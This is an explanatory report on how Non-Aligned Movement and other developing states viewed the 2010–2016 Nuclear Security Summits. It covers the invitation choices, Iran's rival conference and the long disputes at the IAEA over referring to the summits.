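# Non-aligned suspicion of the Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016

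## What were the Nuclear Security Summits, and who are the non-aligned states?

The Nuclear Security Summits were four meetings of national leaders, held between 2010 and 2016, on keeping nuclear material from terrorists. US President Barack Obama started them and hosted the first and last in Washington. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul, and the Netherlands hosted the third in The Hague. Around fifty governments attended each summit by invitation, and all their commitments were voluntary.

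Some developing states distrusted the summits, including several that took part. Most of them belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, or often acted with it. *The April 2010 Nuclear Security Summit*, an early account of the first meeting by Diehl and Humphrey, describes the goal as "relatively non-controversial". The disagreement was over who set the agenda, what was kept off it, and what the voluntary promises might later become.

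### Security, safety and safeguards

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage or other malicious acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material. *The Legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit* (Hibbs, 2012) describes a case in Moldova, where police in 2011 caught smugglers who had tried to hide stolen highly enriched uranium (HEU) behind shielding. HEU is at least 20% uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Some HEU can be used directly in a bomb, as can plutonium once it has been separated from spent reactor fuel.

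Nuclear safety concerns accidents. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power plant, and reactor cores melted. Nobody had attacked the plant, so this was a failure of safety. Security and safety still overlap, because a saboteur who cut the cooling could cause much the same disaster.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna uses safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, to verify that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. According to a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington, inspectors compare what they see at a plant with what the government has declared, and return regularly to check seals and collect surveillance recordings.

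International law treats these fields very differently. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the main non-proliferation treaty must accept safeguards, but security has stayed largely a national matter. The chief binding treaty on security is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which in 2010 mostly covered material in international transport. States had agreed in 2005 to amend it to cover domestic material and facilities, but too few had ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

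The meaning of "nuclear security" had also been broadening. According to a draft IAEA glossary (2020), the agency's guidance began with the physical protection of nuclear material. After 2002 the agency widened the field to include computer security, smuggling and other radioactive material, such as the sources that hospitals use. A country with no uranium or plutonium could therefore have nuclear security duties.

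### The exchange at the heart of the NPT

Nearly every state has joined the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The treaty is an exchange. Most members give up nuclear weapons for good. The five members that already had them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) remain recognised weapon states but commit to pursuing disarmament. All members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. In *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic*, Obama (2009) described the deal in almost these terms and called it sound.

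Some of these duties are easier to enforce than others. Inspectors can check whether a state without nuclear weapons is keeping its promise, but the weapon states' promise to disarm has no deadline, so no inspector can report them for being slow. Non-aligned states have long complained about this. In 2014 Indonesia's foreign minister, speaking for the Movement's NPT members, called disarmament their top priority and affirmed their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

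That right matters to developing states because it is the part of the exchange that can bring them concrete benefits. The benefits of disarmament, if it happens, are diffuse and shared by everyone. A power reactor produces electricity, a research reactor trains engineers, and medical isotopes help doctors find and treat cancer. But much of the technology can also be used to make weapons. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations, for example, can also enrich it for bombs. States that sell nuclear equipment therefore restrict what they sell, and buyers have learned to look closely at any new reason for restriction.

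Nuclear security affects this directly, because some civilian work has used bomb-grade material. Research reactors have used HEU as fuel, and producers of medical isotopes have used it too. Hibbs put the amount of weapons-grade uranium in civilian use in states without nuclear weapons at more than 20 tons, out of a world total of about 1,600. Replacing it with low-enriched uranium, which is enriched to less than 20%, removes a target for theft but requires laboratories to change equipment that works. Hibbs adds that many developing countries were wary of commitments that would cost money, tie up scarce staff or limit their freedom of action, and these concerns probably mattered a good deal in practice.

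Obama was aware of the problem. He said in Prague that no approach would succeed if it rested on "the denial of rights to nations that play by the rules".

### The IAEA, the Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology, applies safeguards, and helps states with nuclear security when they ask. Its experts write guidance, train officials and review the protection of nuclear sites. Every member state has a vote in its General Conference, and the agency had roughly 150 members when the summits began.

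A government can also ask the agency to circulate a text to all members as an information circular, with a number beginning INFCIRC. The United States did this with the leaders' joint statement two days after the first summit, and the statement became INFCIRC/790, as the IAEA's *Communication Dated 15 April 2010 Received from the Resident Representative* records. A text can be circulated this way without every member having agreed to it.

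The Non-Aligned Movement is older than the NPT. Its first summit met in Belgrade in 1961, largely on the initiative of Yugoslavia's president, Josip Broz Tito, and brought together states that did not want to align with either the United States or the Soviet Union. According to NTI's *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, the Movement has no formal constitution and no permanent secretariat. The chair rotates, and the chair's diplomats do the administrative work. Decisions need consensus, which in practice means substantial agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

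The Non-Aligned Movement had 118 members and 17 observers in 2010, and NTI now lists 121 members and 18 observers. Members help form common positions, and the chair or another designated state speaks for them. Observers attend meetings but do not take part in those decisions. Brazil, Mexico and China are observers. Brazil and Mexico often side with the Movement on nuclear questions, so a list of members alone would leave out two of the more outspoken states.

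The Non-Aligned Movement's membership is very mixed. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and have not joined the NPT. Singapore and Cuba agree on little. Iran delivered the Movement's statements at the 2015 NPT review conference, although no summit host had ever invited it. A "non-aligned position" is therefore a negotiated text and a poor guide to how strongly any one government feels.

The Group of 77 is separate from the Non-Aligned Movement but has many of the same members. Developing countries formed it in 1964 to bargain together over trade and development, and it now has more than 130 members. At the IAEA it speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". The two groups have had a joint coordinating committee in New York since 1994. Brazil is a full member of the Group but only an observer in the Movement.

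### From Prague to the last summit

In his Prague speech on 5 April 2009, less than three months after taking office, Obama set out three tasks. The first was to move towards a world without nuclear weapons, which he thought might not happen in his lifetime. The second was to strengthen the NPT. The third was to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists, and he set a target of securing all vulnerable nuclear material around the world within four years. He promised a global summit on nuclear security within a year. He also wanted to turn two looser ventures, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism and the Proliferation Security Initiative, into lasting institutions.

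The summits dealt only with the third task. Diehl and Humphrey suggest that Obama had chosen a narrow subject that the guests would not fight over. In practice, the subject was even narrower. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* notes that the meetings covered only civilian material, not the security of military stocks, meaning the HEU and plutonium in weapons, weapons programmes and naval fuel.

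| Summit | Dates | Countries | International organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 12–13 April 2010 | 47 | European Union, IAEA, United Nations |
| Seoul | 26–27 March 2012 | 53 | the same three and Interpol |
| The Hague | 24–25 March 2014 | 53 | the same four |
| Washington | 31 March–1 April 2016 | 52 | the same four |

Presidents or prime ministers led 38 of the 47 delegations at the first meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *World Leaders Vow to Boost Nuclear Security*. No American president had hosted so large a gathering of leaders since 1945. The meeting was deliberately timed to come a few days after the United States and Russia signed New START, a new arms reduction treaty, and before the five-yearly conference to review the NPT, due in May.

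For the Seoul summit, the hosts added Azerbaijan, Denmark, Gabon, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania to the participants. They also widened the agenda to cover radioactive sources and, after Fukushima, the overlap between nuclear security and safety. Hibbs thought the new topics should appeal to the many states with no enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which tended to see nuclear security as a problem for advanced countries and nuclear powers.

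The same 53 countries came to The Hague. By then, preparing for a summit had become a diplomatic process of its own. Each government appointed a "sherpa", an official who negotiates for a leader before a summit. According to the official Nuclear Security Summit's *2014* page, the sherpas first met in Istanbul in November 2012, sixteen months before the leaders did. They settled most of the text before the leaders arrived, so a government without a sherpa at these meetings had little chance to change it.

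Russia stayed away from the last summit, which is why the count drops to 52. In the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016), the leaders declared an end to the process "in this format" and attached five action plans. Each plan assigned follow-up work to an existing body or initiative: the United Nations, the IAEA, Interpol, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, and the Global Partnership, a funding group that the G8 countries had set up. Forty states also agreed to keep their officials meeting in a Nuclear Security Contact Group. The four-year deadline that Obama set in Prague had passed three years earlier. Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit* judged that the series had made real progress but had not secured all vulnerable material.

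The Non-Aligned Movement had 17 members among the 47 countries at the 2010 summit and 19 among the 53 at the 2012 and 2014 summits, based on a comparison of the guest lists with the Movement's membership. They included Egypt, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. Around a hundred other members never attended a summit.

### What the summits produced

Each summit ended with a communiqué that every participant had to accept, and this requirement shaped the language. For example, in the White House's *Communiqué of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* (2010), leaders encouraged the conversion of reactors from HEU to low-enriched fuel "where technically and economically feasible", so a government could endorse the sentence without converting any reactors. The Arms Control Association's *States Make New Nuclear Security Pledges* reported that after the Seoul summit its host,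 President Lee Myung-bak, acknowledged that the communiqué imposed no legal obligation.

The 2010 summit also adopted a work plan, the only one of the series, which turned the communiqué into specific steps. The White House's *Work Plan of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* describes itself as a political commitment that states would carry out "on a voluntary basis". One item concerned Resolution 1540, the 2004 decision in which the UN Security Council obliged all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. States must report to the Council on what they have done to comply, and Diehl and Humphrey found 29 that had never sent a report. Summit participants agreed to help other governments complete theirs, so a voluntary commitment supported a duty that the Security Council had made binding.

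National pledges, or "house gifts", were promises that a single government made about its own conduct. Ukraine's is probably the best known. It promised in 2010 to give up all its HEU, and had shipped out the last of it by the time of the Seoul summit. According to the Nuclear Security Summit's official page, 32 countries made more than 70 pledges in 2010. The Arms Control Association counts 67 pledges by 30 countries, and estimates that governments had completed about 80% of them before Seoul. All 53 participants made a pledge at one summit or another.

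The 2012 summit in Seoul introduced "gift baskets", joint statements in which some participants made commitments that went further than the full group would accept. These statements didn't require consensus, because a reluctant government could leave its name off. In one of the first, Indonesia and 17 other states agreed to draw up a kit of model legislation to help countries bring their laws into line with the nuclear security treaties. Indonesia, a leading non-aligned state, led this effort, which makes it hard to divide the participants neatly into supporters and sceptics. The Arms Control Association counts 13 gift baskets in 2012, 14 in 2014 and 21 in 2016, although Brookings counts only 13 in 2016. In Seoul, 48 of the 53 countries joined at least one.

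### The charges

The complaints against the summits came from non-aligned governments, from Russia and from some independent critics. There were five main ones:

- The hosts chose the guests, so a minority of governments took decisions on a matter that concerned all of them.
- The summits bypassed the IAEA, where every member state has a vote, and then handed it work that most of its members had not discussed.
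- The organisers put security ahead of disarmament by concentrating on a small quantity of civilian material and leaving aside arsenals and military stocks, a charge that Inter Press Service's *Strange Spectacle* (2016) repeated as the last summit closed.
- Tighter security could become a reason to deny developing states peaceful nuclear technology, or could make that technology more expensive.
- A self-selected group was writing rules outside the treaties that are open to all, and other states would later come under pressure to follow them.

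## Who was invited, who was left out, and who objected?

The United States chose the guests for the first summit, and later hosts kept all of them on the list. Laura Holgate, the White House official who led the preparations for all four meetings, started the job in August 2009 with little more than a thin file. She recalls in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that her team first decided what the meeting should achieve and who should attend. Obama wanted a group small enough for a real discussion, made up of governments that each had something at stake. The organisers therefore worked outside existing bodies such as the IAEA, which also let them avoid some of the procedures that slow negotiations at the United Nations.

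### A small meeting that kept growing

The early target was to invite around 20 countries, according to CSIS, a research institute in Washington. *The controversial legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit* (Matchett 2018) puts it at 25, citing interviews with Holgate and with Gary Samore, who also worked on the summits in the Obama administration. Obama had invited 43 countries by December 2009, according to Charnysh's *Work on Nuclear Security Summit Progresses*. The list had reached 45 by late March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Summit Set to Host World Leaders*, and 47 countries came in April. The number rose to 53 for the Seoul summit.

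Samore argued for a small meeting. He told Matchett that the aim was to focus "on the countries that really count", because only a few states mattered much for nuclear security. He thought large multilateral meetings were less efficient. American officials also worried that a big meeting would let in spoilers, drift onto side issues or produce an empty text.

Holgate says the countries her team picked hold more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable HEU and plutonium. But a much shorter list would have covered the same material. Holgate now counts only 22 countries that have any. The number was higher in 2010, before Ukraine and some others gave theirs up, but many of the 47 guests must have been there for another reason.

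Holgate told Matchett that the organisers sought a diverse list of invitees, mixing regions, ideologies, nuclear-armed and unarmed states, and states with and without nuclear power. They knew they would have to justify leaving most countries out, and a varied list made this easier. Matchett adds that the United States expanded the list partly to head off criticism.

Officials described the criteria in slightly different ways. Bonnie Jenkins, who coordinated threat reduction programmes at the State Department, told Charnysh that they included fissile material, nuclear fuel facilities, involvement in international agreements and regional balance. The day before the summit opened, a journalist asked Holgate why Azerbaijan had not been invited. According to the White House's *Press Briefing on the President's Bilateral Meetings*, she replied that there was "no magic to the process" and that the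 organisers could not invite every country with some nuclear connection and had wanted a representative group.

This left much room for discretion, and some choices were hard to explain. In *Nuclear Security Summit opens in Washington*, Varadarajan (2010) compared several countries' nuclear industries and HEU stocks with the guest list. The table shows his figures beside the guest lists for the first two summits.

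| Country | Nuclear industry or material in 2010 | Washington 2010 | Seoul 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 370 megawatts of nuclear power | Yes | Yes |
| Georgia | No nuclear programme to speak of | Yes | Yes |
| Hungary | Four reactors, 10–100 kg of HEU | No | Yes |
| Romania | Nearly 1,500 megawatts, 10–100 kg of HEU | No | Yes |
| Bulgaria | Two reactors, 10–100 kg of HEU | No | No |
| Uzbekistan | 100–1,000 kg of HEU | No | No |
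| Niger and Namibia | Nearly 18% of the world's mined uranium between them | No | No |

Uzbekistan, Niger and Namibia all belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, and none attended a summit. Uzbekistan is the most puzzling omission, because it had more highly enriched uranium than any other country in the table.

CSIS reports that many countries wanted to attend but were not invited, though it names only Bulgaria. Matchett thinks the exclusion of Portugal and Belarus was also hard to justify. Bulgaria belonged to both NATO and the European Union, so its exclusion does not easily fit the view that the guest list separated the West from other countries.

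Varadarajan reports that the United States never intended to invite Iran or North Korea, because of its political differences with both. GRIP, a Belgian peace research institute, regretted the absence of Iran, North Korea and Syria, which it considered the countries of most concern.

Iran's exclusion was especially contentious because Iran is a party to the NPT, while India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined it, regularly attended the summits. The Diplomat's *Why the Nuclear Security Summit Alone Won't Stop Nuclear Terrorism* (2016) argued that this selectiveness weakened the summits' authority and discouraged Iran from complying with nuclear norms. Weitz's *Nuclear Security Summits under Review* (2012) reports that Chang-Hoon Shin, a South Korean policy expert, considered the three countries' presence one of the summits' merits. An invitation-only meeting could include nuclear-armed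 states outside the NPT, but to Iran the arrangement could easily look like a reward for not joining the treaty.

### Half the room, a seventh of the Movement

Nayan (2012) calculated in *The Non-Aligned Movement and Nuclear Security* that the 17 members at the first summit made up only about 14% of the Movement's 118. Seven observers also came: Argentina, Armenia, Brazil, China, Kazakhstan, Mexico and Ukraine. Together they made up 24 of the 47 countries, or 51%. A defender of the summits could cite that share as evidence of non-aligned representation, while a critic could object that the hosts had left out six in every seven members.

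The 51% figure is slightly inflated because it includes China, a recognised nuclear-weapon state. Members alone made up 36% of the countries present. They were also unevenly spread across regions, with only one from Latin America and the Caribbean (Chile) and five from Africa (Algeria, Egypt, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa). Gabon joined at the Seoul summit. Polity's *Africa and the geopolitics of global nuclear security governance* (2014) warned that Africa's low participation might lead to nuclear energy programmes that were more self-reliant and less accountable internationally.

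The non-aligned countries that attended did not act as a bloc. Nayan found that the members present in 2010 never made a joint proposal in the negotiations, and that the observers did not work with them either.

### Iran's rival conference

Four days after the Washington summit closed, Iran opened its own conference in Tehran. Its slogan was nuclear energy for everyone and nuclear weapons for no one. Yoshihara (2010), in *Tehran International Conference on Disarmament and Non-proliferation opens*, reported that about 200 officials and researchers from roughly 60 countries were taking part, according to the Iranian foreign ministry, which organised the event. Iran's foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, said that Washington had discussed protecting nuclear material and that Tehran would stress disarmament instead.

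Some governments, including China, India, Pakistan and Singapore, sent people to both meetings, so going to Tehran did not amount to rejecting the Washington summit. Nor did it mean endorsing Iran's position. On 20 April, Singapore formally disowned the document Iran had issued as the conference's conclusion. The Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA Spokesman's Comments in Response to Media Enquiries* (2010) called the document misleading and said that delegates had neither agreed to issue it nor discussed its contents.

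Iran circulated the text anyway, sending it to the UN Secretary-General with the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 April 2010* (2010) and to IAEA members as INFCIRC/794, through the IAEA's *Communication Dated 28 April 2010* (2010). Both documents presented it as the chairman's conclusion, a title that does not imply that anyone else had agreed. Iran later complained that the Washington summit had been too selective, but the governments that adopted the summit's communiqué had at least negotiated it for months.

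### The argument in Vienna

The minutes of the IAEA's General Conference in September 2010 show more clearly who objected, because they summarise what each delegate said. Germany introduced a draft resolution on nuclear security with a paragraph noting the Washington summit. The drafters had chosen "noting" over a warmer word such as "welcoming".

Cuba objected at once. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2010), the Cuban delegate said that Cuba supported the agency's security work and opposed all terrorism. However, Cuba could not accept a reference to a meeting that had not been open to every IAEA member, because nuclear security concerned them all. Venezuela and Iran agreed. The American delegate replied that the summit's work plan would reinforce the agency's own programme, and that states not represented in Washington were welcome to help carry out the plan. This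 was a real offer, but it gave those states no say in the plan's contents.

The dispute continued the next day, as the IAEA's *Record of the Fifth Meeting* (2010) shows. Cuba, Iran, Libya, Nicaragua and Venezuela wanted the paragraph deleted. Nicaragua and Venezuela said that the summit had not been a truly international meeting. Libya pointed out that it had not been there and was not bound by the work plan. Iran's delegate said that his objection concerned only how selective the summit had been, not whether it was relevant to the agency's work.

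Eight states defended the paragraph: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Russia and the United States. All eight had attended the summit, and none of the five objectors had. Nigeria defended the paragraph even though it was a member of the Movement.

States divided differently over disarmament. Egypt wanted to restore a paragraph from the 2009 resolution on the need for progress towards nuclear disarmament. Algeria, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, which had all attended the Washington summit, supported this, as did Cuba, Iran, Libya and Syria, which had not. Egypt and Brazil were willing to argue with the United States in public, but neither spoke against mentioning the summit.

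### Two accounts of the objectors

Nayan wrote his study at a New Delhi research institute ten days before the Seoul summit, and he was hopeful about the process. He found that the Movement had taken no collective position on the summits, or even on nuclear security. Its official documents still avoided the phrase "nuclear terrorism". Many members had at first thought the threat was remote and suspected it was a pretext for disrupting nuclear energy programmes in developing countries.

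He also found a good deal of practical cooperation. Non-aligned participants led regional meetings on nuclear security in Latin America and South-East Asia, attended by countries that had not been at the summit. Afghanistan and Belarus were not at the Washington summit but belonged to the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, while Egypt attended the summit but had not joined the Initiative.

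An invitation also did not mean that a government was more committed than others. By November 2011, 106 countries had adopted the IAEA's voluntary code of conduct on radioactive sources, and most of them had not attended the summit. Eight summit participants had not adopted it, seven of them members of the Movement.

Matchett, writing six years later, found a sharp divide among non-aligned states. Those excluded from the summits had led the criticism, while participants such as Egypt and Brazil had avoided strong criticism.

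These accounts are compatible. Nayan was mainly describing the Movement as a body and its members' practical work on nuclear security, while Matchett was asking which governments attacked the summits as a forum. A government could do that work and still dislike the forum, as Cuba said it did.

Both accounts need some qualification. Nayan wrote that no outside country had publicly opposed the summit's idea of coordinating efforts on nuclear security. This is true only in a narrow sense, since five governments had already tried to keep the summit out of an IAEA resolution. The participants were not always mild, either. Nayan notes that Egypt warned in its Washington statement against "any unjustified restrictions". South Africa attended all four summits, yet *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (Holgate, 2025) describes it as a frequent sceptic of increased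 nuclear security.

### Did exclusion cause the hostility?

Matchett's comparison has an obvious weakness because the United States did not exclude countries at random. Iran was never going to be invited. Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela were also on bad terms with Washington and would probably have criticised an American security initiative regardless of who was invited.

The guests were also a selected group. Six of the 17 non-aligned members at the first summit (Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan, the Philippines and Thailand) were already "major non-NATO allies", a status the United States gives to close military partners. Kazakhstan's president met Obama for an hour the day before the summit, and American officials praised him as a model leader on non-proliferation. It isn't surprising that five months later, in Vienna, Kazakhstan defended the summit.

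The timing offers some evidence that exclusion mattered. In 2009 Cuba and Iran joined the consensus on an IAEA nuclear security resolution that cited decisions of the UN Security Council. In 2010, after the summit, they challenged a new draft's references to both the Council and the summit. But other things had also changed. The new draft cited a further Council resolution that neither country had helped to adopt, and in June 2010 the Council had imposed new sanctions on Iran. Iran made much the same complaint about the Council as about the summit, that a few states were deciding a matter that concerned everyone.

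About a hundred members of the Movement were left out of the first summit, but only a handful spoke against it in Vienna that September. Nayan mentions Afghanistan, Bangladesh and Iraq as outsiders that worked closely with the United States on security and other issues. Invited states could also become critics. Russia defended the first summit in Vienna, but after relations collapsed over Ukraine in 2014, it ended its nuclear security cooperation with the United States and openly criticised the last summit, as CSIS notes.

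A better test would be whether countries that missed the first summit and attended the second, such as Gabon and Azerbaijan, changed their tone. Matchett does not report such a test.

What happened after 2016 does not settle whether exclusion was the main cause of the hostility. If it was, the hostility should perhaps have faded once the summits ended, but Holgate reported in 2025 that the "traditional challengers" of the IAEA's role in nuclear security had become more vocal and more aggressive. Grievances over the summits, however, can last after the meetings end. In her 2026 article, Holgate suggests that the gap between North and South on the nuclear threat may have closed slightly during the summits and has since widened, but she ran the summits and so has an interest in this account.

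Both explanations are probably partly right. The loudest critics would have objected even if they had been invited. But their exclusion gave them an argument that governments with no quarrel with Washington could also accept. This may be why outsiders later hesitated to sign the summits' pledges and why diplomats in Vienna avoided naming the summits.

### Would ten more countries have mattered?

Holgate told Matchett that only about ten more states would have joined if invitations had been entirely open. This estimate weakens the case for a small meeting, especially since Holgate organised the summits. If each leader speaks for five minutes, 53 leaders take nearly four and a half hours, and expanding to 63 would add fifty minutes. That would be inconvenient but would hardly change the kind of meeting it was. CSIS argues that the summits had already lost the advantages of being small when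 they grew from about 25 countries to about 50. They were by then too big for an intimate discussion, but they still left out enough countries to cause resentment.

However, the estimate may be too low. Holgate credits Obama's "star power" with drawing in leaders for whom nuclear terrorism was not a top concern, and CSIS describes states that had shown little interest in the subject lining up for photographs with him. An open invitation in 2010, when he was at his most popular, might have attracted many more than ten.

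It also matters which countries the ten would have been. The communiqués needed everyone's consent, so a single determined government could have held one up. Ten more countries like Portugal would have been harmless, but Iran alone might have blocked a text. Matchett accepts that there may have been a practical case for leaving out Iran and Cuba, whose aims were so different from Washington's.

Some of the invited governments also raised objections, but the summits went ahead. Pakistan strongly resisted any mention of nuclear forensics, the techniques for tracing where seized material came from, in the 2010 documents. Nayan reports that a dispute at one preparatory meeting over monitoring nuclear facilities seemed for a time to threaten the whole process. According to CSIS, several participants pushed for stronger language on disarmament in 2012 and delayed agreement on the communiqué until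 the last days before the summit.

They survived partly because, as Matchett points out, the most substantial promises came through gift baskets and did not need consensus. This is the strongest argument for a more open invitation list, though it was weaker in 2010. Gift baskets did not exist yet, so the first summit's organisers had more reason to fear a veto than later organisers did.

Matchett recommends opt-in arrangements, which any government can join by accepting a set of principles. Uninterested states stay away, which keeps numbers down without anyone having to reject a country. CSIS adds that the United States should have shared the leadership more widely. According to Weitz, Russia was supposed to host the second summit but withdrew, and South Korea took its place. CSIS's model for shared leadership was the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States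 and Russia chaired together and which had 82 partner countries by 2012. But by 2025, Holgate reported, the Initiative had suspended its work because its two chairs could no longer run it together.

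## Did the summits bypass the International Atomic Energy Agency?

The guest list caused more resentment because the IAEA had already been working on nuclear security for forty years. *Nuclear Security Diplomacy Beyond Summitry* (Findlay 2014) traces this work back to 1970, when the agency began developing guidelines on physical protection. The agency later hosted the talks that produced the physical protection convention. After the attacks of September 2001, it set up an Office of Nuclear Security and began working from four-year plans. The 35 member states on its Board of Governors approve these plans, and any IAEA member can raise the subject at the yearly General Conference.

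The charge is that a self-selected group set priorities that the IAEA, where every member has a voice, should have set. By 2014 the group had 53 countries and the IAEA had 159. The charge could mean that the summits took work or authority away from the IAEA, or that the participants steered it from outside by agreeing on its priorities before the other members had a say.

### What the leaders promised the agency

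The leaders never proposed to replace the IAEA, and their language about it became warmer over time. In 2010 they affirmed its "essential role". They promised to work to give it the structure, resources and expertise it needed, but only for its "mandated nuclear security activities", which they tied to its Statute, its General Conference resolutions and its own security plans. Findlay takes this to mean that they supported only what members had already authorised. At the Seoul summit the leaders spoke of the agency's "essential responsibility and central role", using the agency's own word, "central", for its position.

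In the Obama administration's *Joint Statement—Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016), the leaders repeated this phrase and extended it to the writing of international guidance. They also gave the IAEA a "leading role" in coordinating the work of other organisations. The action plan for the IAEA was "in support of" a body to which their countries already belonged, so it was a voluntary promise by some members about their own conduct. It placed no duty on the agency or on countries that had not attended.

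The leaders praised the agency, but Findlay found that neither the Washington nor the Seoul summit gave it a new task or any collective funding. Several governments individually pledged money or offered to host peer reviews, in which foreign experts examine a country's nuclear security. In Washington the leaders discussed the agency over lunch and held no formal session on it. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, attended the summits. Findlay believes Amano could participate fully, but the American delegate in Vienna described him as an observer, according to the IAEA minutes.

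Defenders of the summits replied that they helped the agency. According to the IAEA minutes, South Korea's delegate told the General Conference in 2012 that the summits boosted the agency's role. A speaker in a General Assembly debate called the summits and the agency's work "mutually reinforcing" (United Nations, 2014). Some evidence supports this. Findlay credits the summits with winning the agency more political and material support, and thinks they help explain why 125 states registered for its 2013 security conference, up from 76 at a similar meeting in 2009. But the agency had also added a day for ministers in 2013, and its security work had been growing since 2001, so the summits probably deserve only part of the credit.

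### The argument that kept coming back

In 2016 Rafael Grossi, a former senior IAEA official who became the agency's director general in 2019, spoke at a meeting of non-governmental organisations held alongside the last summit. The Diplomat quoted him as saying that "in Vienna we cannot mention the Nuclear Security Summit". He admitted that this sounded comical, but said that if anyone did mention it, some delegation from outside the summit group would object and ask why it should take instructions from 53 countries.

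The minutes of the General Conference confirm the objections but not the ban. Delegates named the summits every year, and so did some of the resolutions they adopted. The 2010 dispute, for example, ended in a trade. The IAEA's *Resolutions and Other Decisions of the General Conference* (2011) takes note of the Washington summit and a Cape Town conference on nuclear regulation in one paragraph, and of Iran's conference in Tehran in the next. Members thus acknowledged the summit and the Tehran conference equally, although Singapore had disowned the latter's published conclusion.

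In 2011, Indonesia found compromise wording that stressed the need to involve all member states and then mentioned the summits. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Seventh Meeting* (2012), Cuba accepted this on the understanding that every member would be invited in future, and Iran said it expected the same. South Korea, which was about to host the next summit, promised only that the meeting would be transparent.

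The Seoul summit was no more open than the first, and the complaints resumed the following September. Iran said its hopes had not been fulfilled and that its Tehran conference should also be mentioned. Venezuela said it could not endorse the results of meetings in which it had not taken part.

The exchanges became rather petty. In the IAEA's *Record of the Third Meeting* (2013), Iran's delegate pointed out that the words "in an inclusive manner" looked out of place beside the names of two summits that had not been inclusive. The chairman put the reference to the summits in square brackets to mark it as not agreed. The American delegate then suggested bracketing a reference to the Non-Aligned Movement's own summit. In the IAEA (2014) minutes, Iran again called the mention of the summits unacceptable.

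The argument continued even after the last summit. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Seventh Meeting* (2016), Cuba objected to a phrase about the role the summits "have played" and wanted either "could play" or "have played for the participants".

In 2013 only Cuba, Iran and Venezuela objected, down from five states in 2010. Nicaragua said it could accept the text. A few states could still cause trouble because the sponsors of these resolutions wanted everyone to agree.

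Agency officials seem to have responded by avoiding the subject. Findlay noticed that neither Amano's speech nor the ministers' declaration at the 2013 conference mentioned the summits. He accepted that some governments might be sensitive about agreed texts, but thought Amano was free to mention meetings he had attended. Grossi was probably describing this habit of caution, since no rule prevented anyone from mentioning the summits.

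### What the Statute covers

Governments argued for seven years over a paragraph that called for no action, partly because the IAEA's Statute, its 1956 founding treaty, gives the agency no explicit role in nuclear security.

Under Article II of its Statute, the agency's objective is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, while ensuring that its help does not serve any military purpose. Its functions under Article III include setting "standards of safety for protection of health" and providing for their application. The Statute has no matching function for protection against thieves and saboteurs. Two resolutions that the General Conference adopted on the same day in 2010 reflect this difference. Members acknowledged the agency's "statutory functions with respect to safety", but on security they noted only its "important role" in developing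 guidance, and added that the guidance was not legally binding.

According to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Meeting* (2015), Brazil's delegate said that members attached great importance to nuclear security although it was not a statutory function. He added that the Board had never endorsed the agency's definition of nuclear security, which came from an advisory group in 2003. Russia disagreed about the definition and pointed to a guidance document that the Board had adopted.

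The lack of an explicit function did not make the work improper, since the agency had done it for decades with its members' consent and the Board and the General Conference had repeatedly approved it. But its mandate therefore depended heavily on what members agreed from year to year. In the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Meeting* (2016), Mexico's delegate said that the preamble of the yearly resolution served to set mandates for the agency. Brazil's delegate argued that members in effect redefined nuclear security every year by writing down what they wanted from it. India rejected this view, and other delegates had said in 2015 that a preamble changed nothing.

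If Mexico and Brazil were right, a paragraph noting the summits brought an outside group's priorities into the text from which the agency takes its instructions. That would help explain why Cuba campaigned for so long over a few words.

### A central role with narrow powers

Many of the governments that wanted the IAEA to lead on nuclear security also wanted to limit what it could do, which is the main difficulty with the charge that the summits bypassed it. In 2010, while Cuba defended the agency's place as the forum for all states, other delegations softened the resolution that guided its work. The draft encouraged states "to apply" the agency's recommendations on physical protection. Brazil asked for "take into account", and the adopted version used "take into account, as appropriate". At India's request, a call on states to take measures against nuclear smuggling became a call to consider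 taking them. Brazil and India had both attended the Washington summit, so this caution was not confined to the states excluded from it.

The African members took a similar position in 2016. Speaking for them, Tunisia recognised the agency's central role in nuclear security, saying it was the only widely recognised intergovernmental body whose remit covered all nuclear material and facilities. But Tunisia also said that nuclear security was entirely the responsibility of each state and must not interfere with a country's choice of nuclear technology.

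Russia, a nuclear-weapon state that had helped in Vienna to defend the first summit, wanted an even narrower role for the agency. The day after Tunisia spoke, Russia's delegate denied that the agency played a central role even in developing guidance, because it was not a regulator and its documents were not binding. South Africa disagreed, although it was often sceptical of new security measures. Its delegate said that states could decide for themselves whether to follow the agency's advice, but that the agency was central to ensuring that nuclear material was secure.

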